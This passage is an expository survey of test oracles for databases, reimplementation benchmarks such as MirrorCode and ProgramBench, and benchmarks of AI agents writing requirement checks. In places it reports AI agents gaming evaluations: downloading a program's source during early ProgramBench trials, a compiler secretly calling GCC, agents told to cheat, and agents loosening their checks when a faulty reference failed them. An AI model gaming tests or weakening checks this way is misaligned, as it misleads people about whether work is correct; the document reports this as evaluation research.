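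MySQL's developers marked seven other reports as duplicates of this one. An optimisation caused the bug by applying a condition inside each half of the combined list before joining the halves, which changed what the condition meant. The developers announced a fix in August.

Whether a test finds such a bug can depend on the exact condition. In *OR condition incorrectly filters out NULL values in derived table with UNION*, Dehler queried a list containing NULL and 1. MySQL returned the right row for "the value is NULL" and for "the value is 1", but it returned only the 1 for "the value is NULL or 1". SQLancer therefore tries large numbers of randomly generated conditions.

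The relation also works for summaries of many rows. A column's maximum must equal the largest of the three parts' maximums. Averages don't combine in this way. If a table contains 1, 3 and 5 and the condition is `x = 1`, the parts average 1 and 4, and the average of those is 2.5, but the true average is 3. The slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020) solve this by adding up the parts' sums and counts separately, then dividing the total sum by the total count.

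*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) reports 175 bugs in MySQL, TiDB, SQLite, CockroachDB and other engines. Of these, 77 were logic bugs and the rest were crashes and unexpected errors. Developers had fixed 125 of the 175. Query partitioning still finds new bugs. *Unexpected query result when using complex boolean expressions with UNION ALL* (Alice Alice, 2025) shows a three-part MySQL query that left out a row containing 0.

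### Moving the condition out of the optimiser's reach

A compiler tester can turn optimisation off and compare the results, but database engines offer no switch for most of their optimisations. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, get a similar effect by rewriting the query:

```sql
SELECT x FROM t WHERE x = 1;
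SELECT (x = 1) IS TRUE FROM t;
```

The first query returns the rows that satisfy the condition, and the optimiser can use an index to find them. The second has no `WHERE` clause, so the engine has to read every row and report whether the condition is true for it. On the table with 1, NULL and 3, it returns true, false and false. Only one value is true, so the first query must return one row.

This exposed a bug in SQLite. In a table whose only value was −1, a query for values that begin with a minus sign returned nothing, because SQLite used an index and wrongly skipped the row. The rewritten query returned "true" for the same row.

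SQLancer compares only the number of rows, so it would accept wrong rows if their number was right. Rigger and Su also tried comparing the rows' contents and found one more bug, which was not in the optimiser. Even on a correct engine, the relation fails for some queries, such as those that use random numbers or the current time, so SQLancer avoids generating them. It also left out subqueries (queries inside other queries), because some of them have more than one valid result.

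In five months, Rigger and Su found 159 bugs in SQLite, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and CockroachDB, and developers fixed 141. Comparing the two queries revealed 51 of them. The others showed up as crashes, failed internal checks and unexpected error messages while SQLancer was running.

Of the 51 bugs, 39 were in SQLite and none were in PostgreSQL. Rigger and Su spent most of their time on SQLite, so its higher count doesn't mean it is the worst engine. Its developers typically fixed a bug within hours, which made it easy to look for the next one. But Rigger and Su also put serious effort into PostgreSQL, and they suggest that it has fewer bugs because it is stricter about what input it accepts.

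### Choosing a row that must appear

In pivoted query synthesis, SQLancer fills a table with random data and picks one row, called the pivot row. It then writes a query that must return that row.

Suppose it picks the NULL row from the table with 1, NULL and 3, and generates the condition `x = 1`. SQLancer has its own small evaluator for SQL expressions, which works out that the condition is unknown for this row. SQLancer then changes the condition to make it true. It keeps a true condition as it is, puts `NOT` in front of a false one, and adds `IS NULL` to an unknown one. The finished query is

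```sql
SELECT x FROM t WHERE (x = 1) IS NULL;
```

If the result doesn't contain the NULL row, the engine probably has a bug. SQLancer doesn't check which other rows the query returns.

One SQLite bug that Rigger and Su found this way had existed since 2013. The table contained a NULL and had an index that covered only non-NULL values. The query's condition, `c0 IS NOT 1`, is true for NULL. SQLite wrongly treated the condition as ruling out NULL, so it used the index and missed the NULL row. Its developers classified the bug as critical.

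Rigger and Su reported 123 problems in SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL and counted 99 as true bugs. The pivot-row check found 61 of these. Another 34 caused unexpected error messages, such as a warning that the database file was corrupt, and four caused crashes. In a later conference talk, they gave the total as 96 unique bugs and said developers had fixed 78 of them.

The method takes more work than the other two because the evaluator needs its own version of every operator it uses. A single comparison operator can take more than 200 lines of code, while the whole method of comparing optimised and unoptimised queries takes fewer than 200. Jaffray (2026), in *Pivoted Query Synthesis*, adds that the evaluator has to reproduce database behaviour that is strange but consistent. The evaluator is still much simpler than a second database engine because it handles one row at a time, so it needs no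 indexes or optimiser and does not have to be fast.

### What an engine that returns nothing can pass

An engine that treated every table as empty would pass both ternary partitioning and the comparison of optimised and unoptimised queries, even though it would miss every non-empty answer. In ternary partitioning, the query without a condition and the three parts would all return no rows, so the results would match. In the other test, the optimised query would return no rows and its unoptimised form would return no "true" values, so those results would match too. Pivoted query synthesis would expose this engine at once, because the tester put the pivot row into the table and knows that the query must return it.

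Other fake engines divide the methods differently:

| Engine | Ternary partitioning | Optimised and unoptimised | Pivoted query synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every table as empty | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Swaps "equal" and "not equal" everywhere | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ignores every `WHERE` condition | Fails | Fails | Passes |

If an engine swaps "equal" and "not equal", the query for `x = 1` returns 3 and the query for `NOT (x = 1)` returns 1. The three parts still add up to the whole table, so ternary partitioning accepts the engine. An engine that ignores conditions returns every row, including the pivot row, so pivoted query synthesis accepts it. Ternary partitioning rejects it because the three queries together return three copies of the table. Rigger and Su suggest that pivoted query synthesis could also generate queries that must leave the pivot row out, which would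 catch this engine.

The real bugs follow the same pattern. Rigger and Su found 51 bugs with unoptimised queries and 61 with pivot rows, and examined whether each method could have found the other's bugs. Pivot rows could have revealed 57% of the bugs found with unoptimised queries. Most of the rest involved rows that the engine should have left out or returned a different number of times. Unoptimised queries could have revealed about 53% of the bugs found with pivot rows. Of the bugs this method would have missed, 18 came from operators or other features that gave wrong results in both forms of the query, much like the engine that swaps "equal" and "not equal". Rigger and Su recommend testing the basic operators with pivot rows first, then using unoptimised queries for the rest.

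A correct database must satisfy each of these relations, but a faulty one can satisfy them too, just as an empty list of jobs passes the dependency check. The relations find so many bugs because database developers make honest mistakes. The person who wrote SQLite's faulty index search wasn't trying to make two forms of a query agree, and the mistake affected only the form that used the index. A system optimised to satisfy the relation could do so by returning nothing for both forms.

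### Relations from newer research

Much of the work since then has gone into finding relations for parts of SQL that the original methods don't cover well. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) replaces part of a query with the value it has on the current data. In the table with 1, NULL and 3, the largest value is 3, so these two queries must return the same row:

```sql
SELECT x FROM t WHERE x = (SELECT MAX(x) FROM t);
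SELECT x FROM t WHERE x = 3;
```

The optimiser can't make this replacement in advance because the table might change between queries, so the engine handles the two queries differently. A mistake in one is therefore less likely to affect the other. The method also tests subqueries, which SQLancer's earlier comparison of optimised and unoptimised queries left out.

Several projects focus on joins, which combine matching rows from different tables. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) uses set theory to derive a relation for inner joins, the most common kind, and developers of the DuckDB engine confirmed three bugs it found. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) instead represents a query's intermediate results in different but equivalent ways.

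A test that compares different ways of running a join misses a bug when they all return the same wrong result. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* (2026) describes a tool called TQS that avoids this by generating queries with known results. TQS splits one wide table into several smaller ones and has the engine join them again. It can work out from the wide table which rows should come back, so an engine that returned no rows would fail the test.

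People designed all these relations by hand. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to design them instead. In its system, Argus, the model writes pairs of query templates that should always return the same result. The templates have gaps, with rules for what can go in each, and a separate stage fills the gaps with pieces of SQL to produce many test queries. This needs far fewer calls to the model than having it write every test.

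The model may propose a false relation. For example, it might propose that a query with no condition returns the same rows as one with the condition `x = x`. This is true for any table without missing values. But on the table with 1, NULL and 3, `x = x` is unknown for the NULL row, so a correct engine returns only 1 and 3 for the second query. A tester who trusted this relation would report a bug that doesn't exist.

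Running both queries on some sample databases is an unreliable way to screen the proposals. If the samples contain no NULL, the false relation survives. A true relation can also look false if every engine in the trial has the same bug, and the tester then throws away the test that would have exposed the bug. Argus therefore keeps a pair of templates proposed by the language model only if a separate program can prove them equivalent.

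### Checking transactions that overlap

Databases must also handle many users reading and writing at once. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. In many engines, transactions are meant to be serializable, which means the results should be the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order. Any order is acceptable, so a test usually has many correct results and can't be written to check for just one.

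Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), in *Elle*, describe a checker for such promises and use it on several databases. One of their examples comes from the database TiDB and involves a list that begins as 2, 1. Transaction T1 reads the list and then appends 4. T2 appends 5, and T3 reads the list. If T3 comes last, there are two possible orders:

| | T1 reads | T3 reads |
|---|---|---|
| T1 before T2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 5 |
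| T2 before T1 | 2, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| What TiDB returned | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 5, 4 |

Each value TiDB returned would be correct in one order of T1 and T2, but neither order produces both values. T1 didn't see the 5, so T1 must come before T2. T3 read a list with 5 ahead of 4, so T2 must come before T1.

Elle automates such deductions. It draws an arrow from one transaction to another whenever the results show that the first must come earlier, then searches for loops, because a loop means that no order of the transactions fits the results.

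The test data has to make these deductions possible. If two transactions each overwrite a number, one with 1 and the other with 2, the final value doesn't always show what came before it. Elle's tests instead append numbers to lists, which keep their whole history. Each number is appended only once, so any number in a list identifies the transaction that wrote it.

Checking serializability for arbitrary transactions is NP-complete. Knossos, an earlier checker for a similar problem, often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred transactions. With the right test data, Elle can check hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds.

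Kingsbury and Alvaro found violations in all four databases they tested. TiDB was supposed to provide only snapshot isolation, which is weaker than serializability but also rules out the loop between T1 and T2. When two transactions conflicted, TiDB reapplied one transaction's writes despite the conflict. Turning off this retry mechanism revealed a second, undocumented one, and a later version disabled both by default. In FaunaDB, a transaction could add 6 to a list and then fail to see it when reading the same list.

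A loop is strong evidence of a fault. Kingsbury and Alvaro argue that if Elle reports one, the database either violated its guarantee in that way or did something worse, such as showing data from a cancelled transaction. Elle can still miss violations, especially when a connection fails and the tester never learns whether a transaction went through. It also handles only individual items, not conditions such as "all accounts below zero". *Detecting Transactional Bugs in Database Engines via Graph-Based Oracle Construction* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that supports these more complex queries.

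Kingsbury and Alvaro note that a serializable database may answer every read-only transaction as if the database were still empty. Placing all those transactions at the start of the order makes the results consistent, even if users saved their data hours earlier. Strict serializability rules this out by requiring that if one transaction finishes before another begins, it also comes first in the order. Elle can test for this by adding arrows based on when each transaction started and finished.

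## Using an existing program as the standard of correct behaviour

When the task is to copy an existing program, the tester can get right answers for any number of inputs by running the original and recording what it does. The tester then runs the copy on the same inputs and compares the results. Database tests, by contrast, often have to work without knowing the right answers.

The tests don't depend on the copy's code, so a programmer can write it in any language, with any algorithm and file structure. In that respect they resemble an output checker. But they are derived from a reference, and they require the copy to reproduce whatever the original visibly does. A replacement for the old job scheduler must still return ABC, and if the old scheduler prints a stray space after the last job, a copy without that space fails an exact comparison.

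### MirrorCode

Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In it, AI agents rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters and compression tools. For each program, the agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no access to the source code or the internet.

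Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from its original test suite, real-world data and inputs that language models helped to write. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The agent can check its work against the visible tests as often as it likes. To stop agents from passing with a lookup table, Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average. It scores submissions on a separate system without the original program, so a submission can't secretly call the original the way Claude's C compiler called GCC for part of its work. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat in trials, and none succeeded against the current setup.

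One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. The task therefore counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI considers the copy nearly perfect.

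When the full benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Some tasks take far more computing than gotree. A single run on one of the largest lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

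As with SWE-bench, the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found no sign of it for several programs that models rebuilt, but did find signs of it for others that models failed to rebuild. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed. If the screen works, the successes are better evidence for this than the failures, which show only that remembering some of a program's code isn't enough to rebuild it.

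### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 200 programs, from small terminal animations to the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. Writing tests for so many programs by hand would take a lot of work, so an AI agent wrote them. The agent studied each program's source code, documentation and existing tests, ran the program on varied inputs, and turned what it observed into tests. It also measured which lines of the program had not yet run and wrote more tests to reach them.

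This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 79.7% of the code on average, while the developers' own tests ran 56.8%. But many of the developers' tests check small pieces of code in isolation. For 12 large programs whose developers also test the program as a whole, the developers' tests covered 66% of the code, slightly more than the 62% covered by the generated tests.

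A test can run a line of code without detecting that the result is wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that flags weak tests, such as those that check only whether the program exits normally, so that the agent can revise them. On average, a dummy program passed 18.5% of a task's tests before they added the filter and 3.7% after. They then deleted every test that the dummy still passed.

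The filter flags any test that accepts either of two results, such as a command that begins with `gcc -c` or `clang -c`. This rule would make little sense in an output checker, but in ProgramBench the reference program prints only one of the two results on a given run, so accepting the other makes the test less exact.

The agent rebuilding the program gets the documentation and a copy it can run, but sees none of the tests. In early trials with internet access, some agents worked out which program they had and downloaded its source code, so the final setup blocks internet access.

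When Yang and colleagues published their results in May 2026, none of the nine models they tested had fully solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks and about half of a task's tests on average. A week later, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang identified the program as cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest tasks. These scores predate models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so they don't show what the best systems can do now.

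When solutions in two different languages pass, this confirms that the tests don't require a particular implementation, but it doesn't prove that the model worked out the program's behaviour by observing it. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model attempting cmatrix wrote the original authors' names at the top of its code in one of four runs, which suggests that it remembered the source. Yang and colleagues tried to limit such recall by forcing models to use a different language from the original. The two Claude Opus models scored lower under this restriction, but all three GPT models scored higher. Simple copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the GPT scores, though a model can also translate code that it remembers.

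Opus 4.7 had very different results on ProgramBench and MirrorCode, which may be partly because the agents did different amounts of work. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on the MirrorCode task gotree. Agents chose to stop in 98% of ProgramBench runs, so the time limit does not explain the low spending. A MirrorCode agent can see that it is still failing visible tests and keep working, while a ProgramBench agent has to decide for itself when it has explored enough. The programs and tests also differ, and critics have argued that some of ProgramBench's tests are unfair.

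### Whether ProgramBench's tasks are possible

Yang and colleagues argue that every task is solvable "by construction". The original program shows that a solution exists, and an agent can run that program on any input a test might use. They also reviewed all 200 programs and reported that no test used a command or option missing from the documentation.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical essay, disputes this with the example of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. According to the essay, the tests cover two seqtk commands that appear nowhere in the material given to the agent being tested, and the agent that wrote the tests knew these commands were undocumented. If this is right, the review missed at least one case.

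The essay also explains why being able to run a program doesn't guarantee that someone can discover what it does. Suppose a program behaves normally unless the user types one secret word. If the word has 12 lowercase letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, and trying a million a second would take around 3,000 years. The test writer can find the word in the source code, which the solver can't see. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this danger in principle, and say that testing such behaviour would penalise models unfairly. They consider ordinary edge cases a legitimate part of the difficulty, because a careful developer would think to try them.

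Nobody has measured how people perform on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or team days, weeks or months. Yang told Snorkel AI that SWE-bench had also seemed impossible to many people at its release, and that benchmarks can now include work that no single person could finish in a reasonable time. That is a fair reason to build very hard tasks, but the harder a task is for people, the less anyone can rely on a human solution to prove that its tests are fair.

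A commenter on the essay objects that the original programs fail some of their own tests. One task's files list 79 such tests, about 10% of its total. However, the files mark these tests as ignored, and Yang and colleagues explain that they discard any test that the original doesn't pass on every run. The failures therefore show that the AI agent wrote many bad tests, but those tests don't affect the scores.

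Some unreliable tests seem to have survived. The developer who adapted ProgramBench for Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, expects the original programs to average below 100% and partly blames tests that give inconsistent results. Repeated runs can't remove all of these, because a test that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five trial runs in a row.

Even a few tests that sometimes fail a correct program matter under ProgramBench's main score, which counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test. If 20 tests each independently fail a perfect copy 5% of the time, it passes all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

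When a copy must pass every test to count as correct, benchmark scores can stay near zero while models improve steadily, then rise quickly. Suppose a task has 770 tests and a copy has a 99% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. It will pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. If the chance per test rises to 99.9%, it will pass them all 46% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also publish the share of tests passed, but they recommend it only for comparing models. They argue that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that passing 90% of the tests doesn't mean 90% of the features work. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests more weight. A rarely used date command would then count less than reading a file, but someone would have to decide how much each feature matters.

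### Separating required behaviour from accidents

Every program does some things that nobody asked for. Its author had to choose some wording for each error message, and may have left the order of a list to the internal layout of a table. Running the original repeatedly removes some of these accidents from the tests:

| Behaviour of the original | Same on every run? | Effect of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
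| Printing the current time | No | Removes the test |
| Ordering a list with a fresh random seed | No | Removes the test |
| Ordering a list by a fixed internal layout | Yes | Keeps the test |
| Wording of an error message | Yes | Keeps the test |
| Rounding of the last decimal digit | Yes | Keeps the test |

For example, if the old scheduler picks randomly between ABC and BAC, a test that expects ABC soon fails on the scheduler itself and is discarded. But if the scheduler always returns ABC because of how it stores the jobs, the test stays. A reimplementation then has to reproduce an order that may have no purpose.

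Some differences between the output of the original program and that of the copy come from the computer each runs on, such as how it formats dates or sorts accented letters. Yang and colleagues avoid these by running both programs in identical software environments.

They deliberately keep the remaining accidents and treat the original program as the complete specification. In their experience, when people try to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents, their judgements are subjective and the work is too slow for 200 programs. The eighth decimal digit, for example, may be irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path. They looked for output that would be especially unreasonable to match exactly. Five programs, including a calculator and two mapping tools, could plausibly produce it, but the tests for those programs didn't appear to check it.

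MirrorCode's designers choose programs by hand. Yang and colleagues describe an early version that used four programs whose documentation came close to a full specification, so that rebuilding them would depend less on guessing hidden behaviour. This reduces the number of arbitrary details without anyone having to judge each test, but it limits the choice of programs.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, adds human review. Its benchmark consists of 250 applications and websites with graphical interfaces, on five kinds of platform. An AI system explores each one and writes tests, and each test is then run on a fresh copy of the original. Tests that fail or give unstable results are discarded. People inspect each remaining test and its run on the original to check that the expected result is valid, unambiguous and faithful to what the application did. They revise or remove tests that don't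 meet this standard, and the test set is then frozen.

Each test starts from fixed data so that the contents of someone's computer don't affect the result. One test loads a prepared log file into an application called Logbert and opens its statistics page, where the verifier checks the exact values and the appearance of the chart.

Human review can catch a test that depends on a confusing sequence of clicks or expects something the application never did. A test that expects a consistent quirk could still pass review, because it matches the original application. The tests allow some variation, since only about 41% require one exact result. A language model judges the visual checks by comparing a screenshot with a written description, so a button in a slightly different place can pass, although the model may also misjudge a screenshot.

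GPT-6 Astra led this benchmark with 58.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 44.2%. These scores average the results of the visual checks and the tests that read text and button states directly. GPT-6 Astra passed all the direct tests on only seven of the 250 tasks (2.8%).

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes a different way to find out which behaviour matters: running other software that depends on the program. If a company's payroll system reads the scheduler's output and works equally well with ABC and BAC, the order doesn't matter for payroll. If the payroll system crashes without the stray space, the space is a requirement, whether or not the scheduler's author intended it. Building Linux with Claude's C compiler was a test of this kind. The method works best for programs that other programs use, and it can miss features that none of them need.

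### Training AI systems to replicate software

Mechanize, a startup that builds training tasks for AI systems, proposed using existing programs on a much larger scale. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) starts from a shortage of tasks. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimate in it that the model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years at five minutes each. They calculate that companies would need tasks amounting to roughly 10,000 years of human work if they used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the initial training of their largest models.

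Nobody could write that many tasks from scratch, but a lot of software already exists. Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, and Barnett and colleagues want to reuse software in the same way. Each task would combine a detailed specification with a reference program, and the model would have to match the program's behaviour exactly. They expect such tasks to teach models to follow long instructions precisely, notice their own mistakes and keep working until everything is right, instead of stopping when the result looks good enough.

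Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests is still hard, and that engineers rarely need an exact copy of a program. The main exceptions are moving software to another language or system and replacing old software. They also doubt that this training would be enough to automate all work, because a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage a project or decide what to build.

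*RECREATIONWORLD* provides some evidence that the skills transfer. Its developers had a model rebuild applications, used the tests to select 35,000 successful attempts, and trained two other models to imitate them. Both models improved on five benchmarks, including ProgramBench, by up to 17.9 percentage points. But they were compared only with earlier stages of the same training, so the results don't show that copying software is better practice than fixing bugs or solving contest problems. The training also used imitation, while Barnett and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning, where flaws in the tests would matter more.

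### What an existing program cannot judge

A copy can pass every test and still differ from the original on an input nobody tried. One commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving a language model both programs and asking it to find an input on which they differ. The copy would pass only if the model found none, so a continuing search for differences would replace the fixed set of tests.

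Comparing outputs also misses some qualities that users care about. Yang and colleagues note that a copy could pass even if it ran orders of magnitude slower than the original or used far more memory. Test writers can add time and memory limits guided by the original's performance.

Such additions don't help if there is no original program to run. An agent asked to write a new kind of scheduling program has nothing to compare its output with, and neither does the verifier. The problem also arises when people change existing software, because the old program can show only what should stay the same. If a company wants its scheduler to start putting urgent jobs first, the old scheduler will keep returning the old order, so someone has to specify which new orders are correct.

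## Why output checkers are hard to build for a new task

Compiler and database testers already have most of what they need: a written standard, several independent implementations, results that software can compare, test runs that take little compute, and decades of recorded failures.

The C standard even lists many of the choices it leaves open. Someone checking a new feature in an ordinary application usually has no such list, and often lacks the rest too.

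### An export feature

Suppose a scheduling application shows a company's jobs and their start times, and the task is "Let users export the schedule as a CSV file". A CSV file is plain text with one row per line and commas between the values.

| What helps a tester | Compilers and databases | The export feature |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | The C standard, each database engine's documentation | One sentence |
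| Independent implementations | GCC and Clang, MySQL and PostgreSQL | None |
| Results that software can read | Checksums, rows | A file whose layout nobody has settled |
| Cheap runs | Huge numbers of generated programs and queries | Perhaps a full start of the application for each test |
| Record of past failures | Decades of bug reports | None |

General descriptions of the CSV format exist, but they make the row of column names optional and don't cover how to write a time. Two careful developers could therefore turn the same schedule into different files. One might write this:

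```
job,start
A,09:00
B,09:00
C,12:00
```

The other might write this:

```
2026-12-07 09:00;A
2026-12-07 09:00;B
2026-12-07 12:00;C
```

The second file has no column names, puts the time first and includes the date. It also separates values with semicolons, as spreadsheet programs do in countries where the comma marks decimals. The checker's author has to decide whether both files are correct. The request also doesn't specify whether to export finished jobs, jobs that a filter has hidden, or the dependencies between jobs. Nor does it specify how the user starts the export, so a test that clicks a button labelled "Export" fails an application that has the command in a menu.

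Some requirements hold under any convention. For example, every exported job must have the right start time, and a program that reads the file must get a job name like "Print, fold" back as one value. The author can write checks for these requirements, but the checker first has to work out which column holds which field.

If the author instead saves the output of one finished version as the expected file, all these choices become requirements, including those the author never noticed making.

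### Accepting every convention or tightening the instruction

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that affects the result. Either the checker must accept every reasonable choice, or the author must change the instruction to allow only one.

Accepting every choice quickly gets complicated, since six independent choices with two options each allow 64 layouts. A tolerant checker can also miss mistakes. Some countries write 2 March as 02/03 and others as 03/02, so a checker that allows both will pass an export that swaps the day and the month by accident. The author can prevent this by testing with 25 March, since there is no 25th month, but has to think of the problem first.

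A checker's author also has to notice when a task allows more than one correct output. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs and fix them, describes a test from its review of hidden tests that required a program to reduce every version number to exactly two parts. A fix that turned version 2.18.1 into (2, 18, 1) would be equally correct but would fail.

In ordinary work, people settle such questions by talking. OpenAI points out that the issues and pull requests behind coding benchmarks come from collaboration, often with long discussions. An agent given only the first message misses the answers that came later.

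Making the instruction more specific makes checking easier, but it can remove part of what the task was supposed to measure. For example, some spreadsheet programs treat a value that begins with "=" as a formula, so a job with a malicious name could run a formula on a colleague's computer. An experienced developer might guard against this without a reminder. If the instruction mentions the danger, the task no longer shows whether the agent would have thought of it, but testing for it without mentioning it may be unfair. A checker that looks for the exact job name will also reject a careful solution that puts an apostrophe in front of the "=".

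*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the AI coding company Cognition. Its task descriptions are deliberately short, a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to infer what the project's maintainers want. To avoid false rejects, a language model adapts some of the tests to the function names and error messages in each submission.

### Whether AI agents can turn a requirement into a check

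AI agents could do much of this work if they could write checks that match a written requirement. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using 291 requirements. A language model produced these by splitting up the detailed specifications of 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects. An agent gets one requirement, the project's code and a reference solution, then writes a check and a set of inputs to run it on. Its instructions are to treat the requirement as the standard, even if the reference solution does something else.

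Zhong and colleagues then run the check on the original program, on a version that violates the requirement, and on at least one "valid alternative", which changes only code that the requirement doesn't restrict. The check is faithful if it rejects the violating version and accepts the others.

One requirement in the job-ordering task is that every job appear exactly once. ABC satisfies it and AB violates it. CAB is a valid alternative for this requirement, although it breaks the separate rule that A and B come before C. A check that expects ABC would catch AB but wrongly reject CAB. Each of the benchmark's valid alternatives likewise satisfies the requirement being checked but breaks a neighbouring requirement of the same feature.

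The violating versions are hard to catch because Zhong and colleagues kept only those that passed the project's own tests. One requirement, from the charting library seaborn, is that a histogram of whole numbers has bin edges halfway between consecutive numbers. For data from 1 to 3, the edges should be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The violating version shifts the inner edges by 0.1 but keeps the outer ones, so it passes a check that covers only the range or the number of bins.

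Language models created and screened these versions. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed the models' decisions on 98% of them. The four agents did as follows:

| Model | Rejected the violating version | Rejected an acceptable version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
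| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent was faithful on more than 63% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more violations than GLM-5.3 but also rejected more acceptable programs, and the two were about equally faithful. A benchmark that measured only violations caught would have put GPT-5.6 Sol clearly ahead.

The rejections of acceptable programs are less damaging than they look, because every valid alternative to the original program breaks one of the feature's requirements, and someone checking the whole feature would want it to fail. Rejecting the original program is a clearer mistake. On a subset of 100 tasks, the agents' checks rejected the original on 0% to 15% of tasks and some acceptable version on 12% to 23%. The higher figures show how often agents checked more than the requirement they were given, so they probably overstate how often a checker for the whole feature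 would reject a correct program.

The agents also wrote checks that were too weak. Zhong and colleagues reran the missed violations with inputs that were certain to expose them. About three quarters of the checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed the violation, as did about a third of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, another seaborn requirement is that a method must return a copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. The violating version returns a copy but also changes the original. A check that confirms only that the result is a new object accepts this version, whatever the input.

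### When the reference solution is wrong

Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 100-task subset with the violating version as the reference solution. The agents had the same instruction to follow the requirement, and nobody told them that the reference was faulty. A careful reader of the requirement could have found the fault and written the same check as before. Every agent did worse, losing between 19 and 31 points:

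| Model | Faithful, correct reference | Faithful, faulty reference | Rejected the correct program, correct reference | Rejected the correct program, faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 46% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 0% | 12% |

The agents could run their checks on the reference solution, and they responded differently when it failed a check. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the check as wrong, and they caught far fewer violations as a result. The share Claude Opus 5 caught fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the reference as wrong, so they still caught nearly as many violations, but they rejected the correct program much more often.

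A likely reason is that a correct reference exposes checks that are too strict. If the reference fails a check, the agent can loosen that check. With a faulty reference, a failure can mean that the check is too strict or that the reference is wrong, and the agent can tell which only by looking at the requirement.

The reference solution for a new task is also new, so no users have found its bugs. An agent that writes checks from that solution may therefore turn the solution's bugs into requirements.

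### Writing tests for a whole application

A checker for a complete application has to cover many requirements. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had agents write test suites for 165 command-line applications from ProgramBench. The agents got a specification but not the program or its existing tests.

The developers' own documentation was too vague for this, so Egashira and colleagues had an AI agent write new specifications from the existing tests. They revised the specifications until unclear wording caused few errors. The median specification has about 5,600 words. On 30 applications with extensive documentation, tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the new specifications caught 25.5% of deliberate faults, while tests it wrote from the documentation caught 4.0%. Most new software starts with a description closer to that documentation than to the new specifications.

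Egashira and colleagues measured a test suite's strength by making an average of 74 mutants per application, each violating one requirement. They discarded any generated test that failed on the correct program and counted how many mutants the remaining tests caught. They also had the same models write each application from its specification and ran the existing tests on the result.

| Model | Mutants caught by its tests | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Existing tests that its own program passes |
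|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
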